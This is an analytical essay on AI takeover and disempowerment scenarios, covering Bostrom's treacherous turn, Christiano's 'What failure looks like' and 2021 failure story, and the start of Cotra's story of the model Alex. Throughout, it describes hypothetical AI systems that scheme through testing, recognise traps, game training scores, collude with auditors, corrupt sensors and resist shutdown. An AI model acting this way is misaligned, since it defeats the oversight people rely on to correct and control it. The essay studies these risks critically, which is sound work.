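# How AI takeover and disempowerment scenarios turn early good behaviour into wider AI autonomy

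## The plot these stories share, and Bostrom's early version of it

An AI takeover scenario is a written account, part forecast and part fiction, of how AI systems could irreversibly gain power over human affairs. In some, the AI seizes power in a sudden coup. Disempowerment scenarios describe a slower loss, in which AI systems gradually replace people in the economy and government until people have little influence. Philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters write such scenarios mostly to make an abstract risk concrete enough to argue about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the end point "loss of control", meaning that general-purpose AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely that is.

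Many of the scenarios share a plot with five stages. An AI system does useful work and behaves well. People conclude from this record that it is safe. They then drop a check or give the system new authority. They come to depend on it because they have arranged their work and institutions around it and would find it hard to go back. Finally, the system does something disastrous when nobody can easily stop it.

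A small-scale version could happen in a hospital. Managers bring in an AI system to suggest drug doses, and a pharmacist checks every one. After a year without a bad suggestion, the managers decide the system is reliable, and the pharmacist starts checking only one dose in twenty. Later the hospital stops replacing pharmacists who retire. When the suggestions go wrong in the sixth year, nobody on the ward notices or remembers how to work out the doses by hand. All of this could happen without the AI having bad intentions. The takeover stories follow the same course with a far more capable system and much larger powers at stake.

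The loosening step is the point at which early success leads people to check an AI less or give it more authority. Stories often have several. A trust ratchet, named after the toothed wheel that turns only one way, is a sequence in which each stretch of good behaviour leads to more autonomy or less checking, and people seldom reverse the change.

An AI system is aligned if it has the goals and principles its developers intended, and misaligned if it does not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment in its glossary as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. This emphasis matters for what follows because people can observe an AI's behaviour but have to infer its goals. Scheming means deliberately behaving well to keep or gain influence while pursuing other goals.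 In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) uses the word more narrowly, for an AI that performs well in training specifically to gain power later for itself or other AIs. A misaligned AI does not have to scheme. It may pursue the wrong goal openly, or have a goal whose bad consequences have not yet appeared.

Autonomy is the range of things an AI may do without a person's approval. Scrutiny is the set of checks people keep on it: tests before release, review of its work, monitoring in use, and limits on which computers and accounts it can reach. Scrutiny and alignment are separate protections. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) states that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, while sufficient safety measures might still control an unaligned one. Researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable system.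 When people loosen scrutiny after an AI behaves well, they give up that protection because they believe the AI is aligned, and if they are wrong, they have neither protection.

A warning shot is a visible failure, small enough to survive, that shows a larger danger. A clear one ought to stop people from giving AI more autonomy, so in these stories warning shots tend to be missing, or people misread them.

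### Whether trust is justified, and whether people would extend it

Scenario authors often conflate two questions. The first is whether good behaviour justifies trust, which depends on how AI systems come by their goals and on what tests can reveal. The second is whether people would in fact relax their checks, which depends on companies, governments, habits and money. Evidence on one question is little help in answering the other. A proof that tests cannot expose a schemer would not settle whether anybody would release an AI because it passed them. Similarly, many cases of people growing careless around machines would not show that the machines deserved more suspicion. The catastrophe happens only if good behaviour does not justify trust and people relax anyway. People who relax around an aligned AI gain the benefits and lose nothing, while the plot stalls at its second stage if they distrust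 a misaligned AI and keep their checks in place.

People can come to loosen their checks on an AI by three routes. On the inference route, they conclude that the AI is safe, as when researchers treat a run of good test results as permission to release it. On the competition route, they can loosen checks without concluding that the AI is safe, because rivals leave no time for them. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, a leading company faces this pressure in a race with China. On the dependence route, people can no longer check the AI or do without it, as in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), where useful systems gain influence across society.

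Dependence is the least intuitive of these, and AI companies are a current example of it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the leading companies are delegating a growing share of their research and development to AI agents and aim to automate it further. That work includes training and evaluating the next model. A misaligned agent could influence the training so that its successor was misaligned too, and could sabotage the evaluations that would have revealed this. The paper calls this loop a "misalignment cycle". Even a company that fully intended to check its AI could be relying on that AI to do the checking.

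The remedy depends on how the AI gains autonomy. Better tests help people who act on the results, but they help much less when a company's managers already suspect that the model is unready and release it anyway to avoid being beaten by a competitor.

Authors also differ in how they support the loosening step. Some only assert it, for instance by writing that the regulators felt reassured. Others stipulate it with a phrase such as "suppose that the company skips the final review", which makes the assumption explicit. Others argue for it with reasons or evidence that hold outside the story, such as experiments in which people stop watching a machine that has worked well so far. These categories describe only the support an author offers, not whether the step is true. An asserted step may well be true, but a sceptical reader has no reasons or evidence to examine.

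### What a passed test is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows how much good behaviour can prove. Suppose that developers have built a new AI and, before testing it, they think there is an 80% chance that it is aligned and a 20% chance that it is scheming. Suppose too that an aligned AI passes every test. Of 1,000 such AIs, 800 would be aligned and 200 would be scheming.

If a schemer never slips, all 1,000 AIs still have clean records after ten thousand tests, and 800 of them are aligned, just as before. The developers may have learned a good deal about what the AI can do, but their confidence that it is aligned is still 80%.

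Now let a schemer slip in 1% of tests, with each test independent of the rest. The chance that it gets through 100 tests is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%, so about 73 of the 200 schemers still have clean records. The aligned AIs now make up 800 of 873, which is 92%. After 500 tests only one or two schemers remain unexposed, and the figure is 99.8%. In general, if a schemer slips in a share s of tests, the chance that an AI is aligned after n passes is

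0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − s)^n)

Developers would not know in advance which sort of schemer they might be facing. Suppose that half of the 200 schemers slip in 1% of tests and the other half never do. As testing catches the careless ones, the share of non-schemers among the systems that still pass rises towards 800 in 900, or about 89%. More testing of the same kind cannot raise it further, because the 100 careful schemers always pass.

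| Tests passed | No schemer ever slips | Every schemer slips in 1% of tests | Half slip in 1% of tests, half never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 80% | 92% | 85% |
| 500 | 80% | 99.8% | 89% |

The encouraging middle column is based on the assumption that a schemer slips occasionally in any situation. Suppose instead that the AI misbehaves only when it could win. Its slip rate in tests is then zero, because the developers can still switch it off or retrain it and misbehaviour would gain it nothing. Once nobody could stop it, the rate might be 100%. The 500 passes are no evidence of how it would behave then, so the developers are back at 80%. Years of good conduct in ordinary use have the same weakness if people could have intervened throughout.

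Developers can try to stage a false opportunity, such as an apparently unguarded server or a planted message that the monitoring is down. Such a trap is informative to the extent that it fools the AI. If a schemer falls for one trap in a hundred, independently each time, the earlier 1% case applies and 500 traps bring the figure to 99.8%. Both conditions are hard to meet. An AI that can recognise one trap will probably recognise similar ones, so 500 variations on a single idea may amount to only a handful of real tests. The conditions also get harder to meet as AI improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. Carlsmith likewise expects schemers to be hard to detect by their behaviour, especially if researchers cannot use interpretability tools, which examine the computation inside a model.

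The more autonomy an AI is about to receive, the higher the probability that it is aligned needs to be. A 92% chance is plenty for a system that sorts email under supervision, but the remaining 8% is an enormous risk if the system will train its own successor.

### Bostrom's sandbox

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the plot an early and influential form in *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 8, Bostrom asks whether doom is the default outcome of building a machine much more intelligent than people. His argument has three premises. The first such machine might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so great intelligence doesn't guarantee benevolence. And machines with very different final goals would tend to share certain intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources,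 which helps with nearly any goal (the instrumental convergence thesis). People need those resources to live, and human bodies are a resource too. A machine with a decisive advantage and the wrong goal could therefore have the power and the reason to drive humanity extinct.

The natural reply is to test the AI in a closed environment and release it only if it proves benevolent. John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, calls this the "empirical testing" objection. Bostrom answers that both friendly and unfriendly AIs have reason to behave well in a closed environment. An unfriendly AI that understood its situation would cooperate until it was strong enough that human opposition no longer mattered. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

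Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI that doesn't care about its own survival might deliberately malfunction in some interesting and reassuring way, so that the engineers who studied the failure would place more trust in the next system, which would have similar goals. An AI might also behave well at first without any deception. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. It passed every earlier test honestly, but the results were no guide to what a smarter version would do. The arithmetic above does not cover this case because it sorts AIs into aligned and scheming, and this one was neither.

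Danaher objects that the argument may prove too much. He compares Bostrom with the sceptical theists, philosophers of religion who defend belief in God against the evidence of apparently pointless suffering. They argue that humans understand too little to infer that suffering is pointless from the fact that it seems so. Bostrom similarly denies that we can infer that an AI is safe from the fact that it seems safe. Danaher argues that if no amount of good behaviour could count as evidence of safety, then either the position leads to absurdity or the danger is even more serious than its proponents supposed. He allows that some evidence might satisfy Bostrom, but finds it hard to tell from the book what that evidence would be.

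The arithmetic supports a milder reading. If schemers never slip, passed tests leave the figure at 80%. The treacherous turn makes passed tests uninformative, but it gives no reason to think that any particular AI is scheming. That reason has to come from elsewhere, and the conclusion then depends mostly on the starting figure.

Carlsmith's estimate of such a figure is one of the more careful ones. He argues that performing well in training may be a good way to gain power. If so, a very wide range of goals would lead an AI to scheme in this way, while only much more specific goals would produce good performance without scheming. But scheming takes extra reasoning, which training may penalise. Training may also keep changing the AI's goals however well it performs, in which case scheming would not protect them. Carlsmith roughly estimates a 25% chance of scheming in an AI that is somewhat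 better than human, has coherent goals, understands its own situation, and that developers have trained by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks. He thinks fairly simple changes to training might lower that chance.

Language models mostly do what people ask, and because they are general systems, their record is more relevant than a car's safety record. But Bostrom also expected AI to behave well at this stage, so good behaviour alone cannot show whether he or an optimist is right. Evidence that a model had no long-range goals, or could not keep up a long deception, would support the optimist more strongly.

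After discussing whether trust is justified, Bostrom considers whether people would extend it even if it isn't. He warns against being too confident that no credible project could overlook such obvious reasoning, then tells a story to show how one could.

In the story, AI spreads into trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. It mostly works, but there are occasional disasters, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic or a drone firing at civilians. Investigators trace these to errors of judgement by the AI. Some people call for tighter regulation, others for smarter systems that would make fewer such errors, and a few predict catastrophe. As development continues, smarter cars have fewer accidents and more precise weapons do less collateral damage, so people conclude that the smarter the AI, the safer it is. Meanwhile, a group of researchers is getting promising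 results with a seed AI, an early general system that can improve itself. They keep it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, where it behaves well, and its behaviour improves as they make it more intelligent.

By this point in the story, anyone who still objects has a lot to overcome. Earlier alarmists have repeatedly been wrong, and the data show a clear trend towards safety. Large industries have a stake in AI, governments see it as vital to competitiveness and military security, and eminent scientists have built careers on it. Researchers are thrilled by the new technique after waiting most of a century. The project has performed enough safety rituals to look responsible, but not enough to slow it down. The sandbox tests have gone as well as they could. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an online excerpt from the book, states that the researchers then let the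 AI out and disaster follows.

The accidents in the story look like warning shots, and people respond to them sensibly. But the accidents come from incompetence, which people fix by making the machines more capable, so each crash leads them closer to a machine that will prove dangerous. Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The cars do crash less as they get smarter, but people are wrong to extend that trend from machines that had nothing to gain by deception to one that does.

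Bostrom's argument that good behaviour does not imply good goals holds without the story. The steps that depend on how people react have weaker support. He openly stipulates that automation mostly succeeds early on, and he stipulates the public's conclusion along with it. The only check that anyone loosens is the sandbox, which the researchers open, while the public merely declines to tighten regulation. Bostrom gives money, careers, national rivalry and impatience as reasons for opening the sandbox. These pressures exist outside the story, but he offers no case in which they overcame a serious test programme, and he asserts that the outcome is "preordained" without showing it. The release is best treated as stipulated, with the beginnings of an argument. That is enough to support his modest claim that a credible project might miss the danger. Showing that one probably would miss it requires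 evidence about how people and companies behave, which a story cannot provide.

In Bostrom's story, the researchers release the AI mainly because they infer from its good behaviour that it is safe, though competition from industry and the military adds some pressure. Dependence on the AI plays little part in the decision, since up to the last moment they could have chosen to keep it in the sandbox and lost only the money and years they had put into the project.

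## What failure looks like: useful systems gain influence across society

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, posted *What failure looks like* on the forum LessWrong in March 2019. In his scenario, companies and governments put many AI systems to work across the economy because the systems are useful. Bostrom's researchers decided to let a single machine out of a sandbox, but these systems are never confined, so nobody makes such a decision.

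Christiano described what he expected to happen if people fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want. He wanted this account to replace the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers humanity. He assumed that AI would improve fairly gradually. If it improved much faster, he thought the same basic problems would arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

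### Part I: people get what they can measure

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder. No quick result shows whether the help was any good, so the helper has to understand the question. Machine learning uses the campaigner's method, trying enormous numbers of strategies and keeping whatever scores well. Christiano therefore expects it to widen the existing gap between what people can easily measure, such as reported crime or wealth on paper, and what they care about, such as safety from crime or real control over resources.

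An automated police force might at first reduce complaints by preventing crimes. Later it keeps complaints low by suppressing them, hiding its failures and giving citizens a false sense of security. Companies that once served their customers start to manipulate them and capture regulators. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable firms, but when they try to use the profits to change the world, their advisers manipulate them into falsely believing they have succeeded.

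Some of the early success is real, and people do get richer for a while. They also notice many of the abuses, choose better measures and restrict the worst manipulation, and for a time this works. Then society becomes too complicated for people to fix these problems themselves, so they pass that work to AI systems too. Those systems also learn by trial and error to satisfy something measurable, though perhaps over a longer period.

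Part I follows the dependence route, in which oversight loosens when people hand over the repairs to AI. Nobody drops a check, and the police still publish crime figures, but people can no longer judge for themselves whether the figures mean anything. They can lose that ability without ever concluding that the AI is safe.

Christiano expects many people to sense that something is wrong. Populist movements push for reform, but mostly in badly chosen directions. Intellectuals disagree about whether things are going badly, because what the AI systems do looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some states do slow down AI, and they quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano asserts this without estimating how far behind they would fall or how soon. The claim matters because a country that could slow down without falling far behind would have time to repair its measures by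 hand.

In the comments under the post, Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make these problems worse, since organisations already chase easy targets and people usually keep influence-hungry companies somewhat in check. Christiano answered that "machine learning" largely means techniques that try a lot of things and do more of what works. He thought the bias towards measurable goals was likely in practice, though not a necessary feature of AI. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, somewhat expected people to solve Part I by default, since they could use better AI to improve their own reasoning. Part I requires AI to get better at hitting targets before it gets better at helping people recognise when those targets are misleading. Christiano's reason for expecting that order is based on the techniques of the time.

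Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, at first read Part I as a story about narrow tools with no goals of their own. Christiano corrected him in a reply to Ngo's essay *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. Christiano said the AIs might pursue the easily measured goals developers used in training, or unrelated goals that arose along the way, and he thought it didn't much matter which.

### Part II: systems that seek influence

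Part II is about those unrelated goals. Christiano gives living organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as examples of things that tend to expand their own influence. Training an AI amounts to searching a vast number of possible decision procedures and keeping those that score well. Once the search reaches procedures that understand the world in detail, those that seek influence will score well too, because performing well is a good way to gain it. Some years later, Erich Grunewald commented that he suspected this argument was circular. Christiano replied with the example of an AI whose goal is to have paperclips in the very long run. It reasons that a good score in training will help it get paperclips, so it earns a good score, and the training process keeps it.

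Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason for concern is that many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, as Carlsmith later argued. But developers shape a system gradually, so it may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to benefit from the strategy. Christiano found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

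*What failure looks like* argues against trying to stay safe by giving more influence to the systems that behave well. If people reward systems that "seem nice and straightforward", seeming that way becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Careless testing can make this worse, since a system seeking influence would work hard to meet whatever standard the testers applied.

Screening could backfire if aligned AIs sometimes fail tests, which the earlier arithmetic assumed they never do. Suppose an aligned AI fails 1% of tests, perhaps because it admits a mistake or delivers unwelcome news, and the testers withdraw any AI that fails once. Of 1,000 AIs, 800 are aligned, 100 are careless influence-seekers that also fail 1% of tests, and 100 are careful influence-seekers that never fail. After 100 tests, about 293 aligned AIs remain, along with 37 careless influence-seekers and all 100 careful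 ones, so the aligned share has dropped from 80% to 68%. After 500 tests it is about 5%, and nearly all the AIs still in service are careful influence-seekers.

The collapse happens because the testers treat an honest lapse like a dishonest one. If they could tell the two apart and kept the honest AIs, the share would rise towards 89%, as in the earlier example, although all the careful influence-seekers would remain. So Christiano has a good argument that a record of niceness is weak evidence, and a more conditional one that selecting for niceness does harm. Both arguments are about whether trust is justified, not whether people would hand out influence in this way.

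Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". They work only while the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge or understanding over the system it polices. Once AI outstrips people, the immune system must also consist largely of AI, and is subject to the same pressure towards influence-seeking.

### A danger that people can see

Early on, influence-seeking systems gain ground by being useful and looking harmless. They earn money for their owners, give policy advice that sounds reasonable enough for officials to keep asking for it, and help people feel happy. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and defends itself when officials try to shut it down. Such failures would be hard to miss, so the scenario is plausible only if people have a reason to keep using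 these systems.

Christiano expects there to be "a general understanding of this dynamic". But people find it hard to pin down how large the risk to the whole system is, and reducing it may be expensive if nobody has found a good technical solution. So they may not respond until they get a clear warning shot.

In Bostrom's story, the public concludes that smarter machines are safer, but Christiano's doesn't require anyone to believe this. A company director could think the firm's AI is quite likely misaligned and still deploy it, because the firm would bear the certain cost of holding back, while the danger is uncertain and shared by everyone. Part II is therefore more about cost and competition than misplaced trust. The AI's good record still matters, but mainly because it leaves worried people without the evidence they would need to justify an expensive response. A better test would help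 if it quantified the risk, but a cheaper remedy would probably help more.

Christiano's exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, supports this reading. Wei Dai listed several catastrophes that the post leaves out. In one of them, AI-run companies merge far more easily than human-run ones can, because AIs can copy one another and combine their goals. Some countries restrict such mergers for safety or ideological reasons. Others allow them to get ahead, and eventually one AI runs a whole economy and turns on humanity. Christiano thought this would aggravate his scenario without changing its outline. He wanted to show failure under something close to business as usual, without relying on aggravating factors such as very fast progress, war or complacency ("people being asleep at the wheel"). Readers could then separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts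 about those factors.

He expanded on this in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP, saying that many people would be vaguely concerned but that it isn't clear what anyone would do about it. Campaigners could ask for an easy fix if there were one. But if they can only tell people to be scared and perhaps stop doing valuable things, he expects everyone to answer that somebody else would do those things even worse.

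The post also suggests that if people do well at "nipping small failures in the bud", they may never get a medium-sized failure as a warning. Engineers who catch every small problem remove the systems that misbehave early and clumsily. The remaining systems either have no bad intentions or are waiting to act on them, so the next serious failure could be one that nobody can reverse.

For this to happen, engineers have to fix the symptom without finding the cause, and people have to learn little from small failures. Neither is inevitable. Aviation investigators study near misses to learn about crashes, and AI developers could study a petty fraud by an AI to learn about larger failures. Two other commenters gave reasons to expect more warning than Christiano does. A reviewer writing as niplav pointed out that influence-seekers have an incentive to move before their rivals, which would give people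 more chance to react. Donald Hobson argued that systems which learn by trial and error would have to cause several public outcries before learning to avoid them, and that mistrust after major failures would slow their adoption. Christiano says only that the medium-sized warnings "may" not come.

### The failure that nobody can undo

Eventually society relies on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. Christiano argues that influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from controlling what follows a catastrophe than from continuing to behave well, so they stop behaving well. This is a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn that involves many systems.

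The catastrophe would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, making the shock worse and pushing other systems into conditions their training did not prepare them for. Frightened people would add to the damage. Afterwards, a number of powerful influence-seeking systems would remain, and people probably couldn't get rid of them. This could also happen more quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that their automated forces ignore it. Avoiding all this would take a large, deliberate effort to reduce dependence on the machines, which Christiano again expects to be expensive.

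Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police one another. He noted that society might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this does not make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai suggested in reply that the AIs might expect people to take back their influence unless the AIs acted, or to hand over even more power in an emergency. He also mentioned China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords without especially strong coordination. Ngo replied that joint action seemed difficult for AIs with the power of today's companies and fairly easy for AIs with the power of countries.

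When Ngo reread the post, he found it "all very vague" and lowered his confidence in the scenario. He could not tell whether the AIs would need control of armies or basic infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate. The criticism also applies to the handover, because a government that wanted to stop in time would need to know how much authority it could safely delegate, and Part II offers no way to estimate that.

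### Could people take the power back?

In the comments under the post, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, objected that the word "influence" misled readers. Dylan Matthews of the news site Vox, for instance, seemed to have pictured persuasive machines and human irrelevance, but no robot armies. Shulman argued that by then any effective army would be robotic, so AI systems seeking influence would end up controlling military force. Christiano agreed about Part II of the post and said he counted control of the military as a central example of influence. But he expected failure to come before AI could defeat a united humanity, and he worried that talk of war would make unity look like a solution when it was only a stopgap.

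They disagreed more about Part I. Christiano thought developers could probably build systems that actually avoid killing people, for example by training them to act in ways that produce videos people rate as acceptable. Shulman replied that Christiano himself had described how such a system could tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that most ways of tampering involve intermediate stages, where a weaker AI could notice hints of corruption. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late. His middle estimate was that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he imagined a near miss in which they have AI good enough to prevent the most overt disasters.

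Shulman's best objection was that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and reverse most of the damage, including manipulation caused by Facebook maximising clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse it, they would go on to lose nearly all control. He expected one extreme or the other, though he could imagine a patchwork in which AI took over the United States and China while Japan's systems stayed under human control. Either way, he thought a long period in which people lived comfortably with slightly wrong AI would be unstable. Christiano did not answer this in the thread. A commenter called SoerenMind offered a partial defence, suggesting that somewhat aligned systems might also aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. People could rely on solutions they were able to check, but then supervising AI would have been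 relatively easy in the first place.

Shulman's objection matters because a trust ratchet has to be hard to reverse. When Filan asked why people couldn't simply stop delegating to AI, Christiano answered that there may be no comparably efficient way to get the work done, and that with, say, 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability, the AIs could prevent people from stopping. The second reason applies only once the AIs are strong enough to resist. Before then, the ratchet holds only if the loss of efficiency deters people from going back, even though some of them can see the danger and have decent AI to help them.

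Christiano also conceded to Shulman that this earlier period might look brief to an outsider, with a robot takeover perhaps a year after it. He focused on it because it was the last time people could have done something. He wrote that "the ship is so sailed" once robot armies are killing everyone.

### The 2021 story: every patch works

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, posted in 2021, describes that period in more detail. Compared with what he expected, alignment in the story is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count and did not present it as his best guess. "Outer" means that the fault lies in what people train the AIs to do. The AIs pursue results that people will judge to be good in hindsight, which isn't the same as good results.

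In this scenario, AI systems run factories, design robots and choose investments. At first people understand what is going on, and they make a lot of money. As the technology gets harder to follow, they start judging it by results, such as whether the company pays its shareholders and whether American cities survive in war games. Some things go wrong. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce a strong quarterly report based on revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the reports from the city stay positive.

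People fix all of these problems. They penalise an AI heavily if a fraud comes to light later, use the corrected accounts in training, and check on the city by satellite. The AIs learn not to do things that people will eventually discover. Christiano explained the logic to Filan using the example of an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. If the manager reviews the work once a week, the employee can cheat in ways that take longer than a week to surface. When the manager starts looking at the whole month, that sort of cheating stops. Each extension works, but only against deceptions that would surface within the new period. Any that remain take longer to surface or are more elaborate than people have ever seen, so the record looks clean whether or not the employee has become more honest.

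Filan asked why people would do something so transparently silly. Christiano answered that it isn't clearly silly, because the employee has never done anything bad under the new rules and it seems that people would learn of any serious misconduct within, say, five years. Whether the AIs could deceive people forever is a complicated empirical question, and it might remain unresolved until they do it.

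People rely more on AI systems with each patch. They audit the auditors and back up every camera with a hundred others. Machines build the new sensors, and other machines maintain the regulations that depend on them. Once drones can steal and kidnap without being traced to their owners, every city needs automated defences. New rules make the attacks traceable and reduce the danger, though nobody quite understands how the rules work. Treaties also seem to work, since nobody is dying. Some people are frightened, and for a while they could still shut everything down. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can provide good forecasts showing this.

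Watchdog AIs also raise alarms, which lead to real reforms early on. Later, people can't tell the true alarms from the false ones and become numb to both. Finally, the systems for detecting problems fail, and no report shows the failure. AI systems corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Checking increases through almost the whole story. People loosen their oversight by handing more and more of the checking to machines whose work they can't assess, without ever switching off a monitor. If the people running an institution measured its caution by counting audits and sensors, they would think it was becoming safer.

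Readers' discussion of the story revealed some weak points. One reader asked why an inspector AI would not earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that people would have to be unable to recognise the plot as bad even after somebody had pointed out all the catches, and he listed this as one way the story was more pessimistic than his real expectations. Another reader asked why governments wouldn't use AI negotiators to agree on a halt. Christiano thought this was feasible, and perhaps the easiest way to avoid the disaster. The race with China therefore explains why no country stops on its own, but it doesn't rule out a joint halt.

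*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) sorts such stories by how suddenly AI improves, whether one AI or many take over, and where the misalignment comes from. In Christiano's stories, AI improves gradually and many AIs take over. Developers train AIs for the wrong thing (outer misalignment) in Part I of the 2019 post and in the 2021 story, while in Part II the AIs acquire goals other than the ones developers trained them on. Clarke and Martin also think strong competitive pressure is probably needed to explain why people in Part I deploy these systems across society after some have warned of the consequences.

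"What failure looks like" (2019) gives a thin argument for why people would loosen their control over AI. Its reasons are that AI systems are useful, that mitigation may be expensive and that the size of the risk is uncertain. These reasons also apply outside the story, and Christiano hedges with "may". But he gives no case in which they led people to hand over this much control, and he only asserts that cautious states would quickly fall behind.

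The 2021 version argues more fully than the 2019 one, though Christiano openly assumes that the patches keep working without fixing the underlying fault and that alignment research finds nothing better. Given those assumptions, he shows why a sensible person would apply each patch and then rely on the system a little more. Inference from good results also plays a larger part than it did in 2019. Good results persuade people that the patched systems are under control, and those who remain unpersuaded keep the boom going because they fear falling behind China.

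People in the 2019 post may fail to act because they never get a clear warning, whereas in the 2021 story they get plenty of warnings but grow numb to the later ones. They fix the early failures, but each fix prevents only the kind of failure they have just seen. In Bostrom's scenario, the public makes a similar mistake by responding to crashes with smarter cars. Christiano offers little historical evidence on how often real institutions respond this way. He told Filan that he found it hard to know the right analogy, but that no way of looking at it seemed very reassuring.

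## AI deployed as scientists: Cotra's story of Alex and Karnofsky's sequel

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) tells a story about one company and one AI, whereas Christiano's stories spread the danger across a whole economy. Cotra, who then worked at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, names Christiano as the person who most influenced her views on alignment. In her story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex passes every safety test, Magma puts a huge number of copies to work, and the copies eventually take control. By transformative AI, Cotra means AI powerful enough to set off an explosion in science and technology that leaves the world qualitatively different.

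### Three assumptions, two of them for the sake of argument

Cotra argues that AI would more likely than not take over if three assumptions held. The first, "racing forward", is that AI companies build the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity. The second is that human feedback "scales far", meaning that the training methods of 2022, applied to larger models and harder tasks, eventually produce AI that can advance science on its own. The third, "naive safety effort", is that companies try hard to make their models behave well day to day, but are not especially watchful for a takeover and take only basic, obvious steps against one.

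Cotra thought the assumption about training was plausible enough to explore, but she did not defend it. She adopted the assumptions about racing and naive safety "not because I believe they are true". In her experience, conversations about AI takeover kept turning into arguments about how people would respond to warning signs, or whether they would build such dangerous systems at all. She wanted to set those arguments aside and work out what would happen if nobody took special precautions.

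Cotra therefore assumes the loosening step, and does so more openly than Bostrom. A critic who replies that real companies would be more careful does not contradict her. She does suspect that her assumptions could come true. If enormously powerful AI is possible, she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race towards it, and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first. The least cautious developers would then lead, and the safety effort that mattered would be naive. But she states this expectation without arguing for it at length.

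She simplifies in other ways too. Magma trains Alex from scratch in one enormous run, keeps it on the company's own servers, and then releases it into a world that AI has not yet changed much. Cotra herself expected slower progress, more specialised models, and years of learning on the job, with no clear line between using one model and training the next. She thought her simplified version was more likely if transformative AI came soon, which she gave a more than 5% chance of happening within ten years. The simplification affects the loosening step because it gives Magma a release day. If real development has no such day, there is no single decision that a more cautious manager could reverse.

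### Behavioural safety and the training game

Alex uses a computer much as an office worker does, looking at the screen and pressing keys. Magma first trains it to predict what comes next in text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Alex then attempts a wide range of tasks, each of which is scored, and the training process adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Some scores come from automatic measures, such as the result of a game, but many come from people. The score for business advice might combine how sensible the idea sounds with how well it works when somebody tries it.

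Magma's safety work uses the same training methods. It aims for what Cotra calls behavioural safety, which means that Alex behaves acceptably in every situation it meets, both in ordinary training and in special tests. If researchers notice Alex giving deceptive answers to some type of question, they write many more questions that invite deception, penalise the deceptive answers, and then test Alex on new questions to see whether it still deceives them. Companies already improved their products in roughly this way. Cotra expects Magma to achieve behavioural safety, so that eventually no test its researchers can devise shows Alex lying, breaking the law or doing harm.

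She argues that an AI could reach this point by "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the people scoring it and knowingly disregarding what they intended whenever that would earn a higher score. To do this, the AI needs situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is a model in training and how the people in charge of it think. Magma would have trouble keeping this knowledge from Alex, because it wants Alex to do AI research and be good at helping people.

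The scores diverge from the intentions because people make mistakes. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score better by hiding the discovery. Modern evaluators would also have mistaken beliefs, and would be susceptible to flattery and likely to overlook rare risks. For example, Alex could cut the day-to-day cost of Magma's supply chain while leaving it more vulnerable to an occasional severe shortage.

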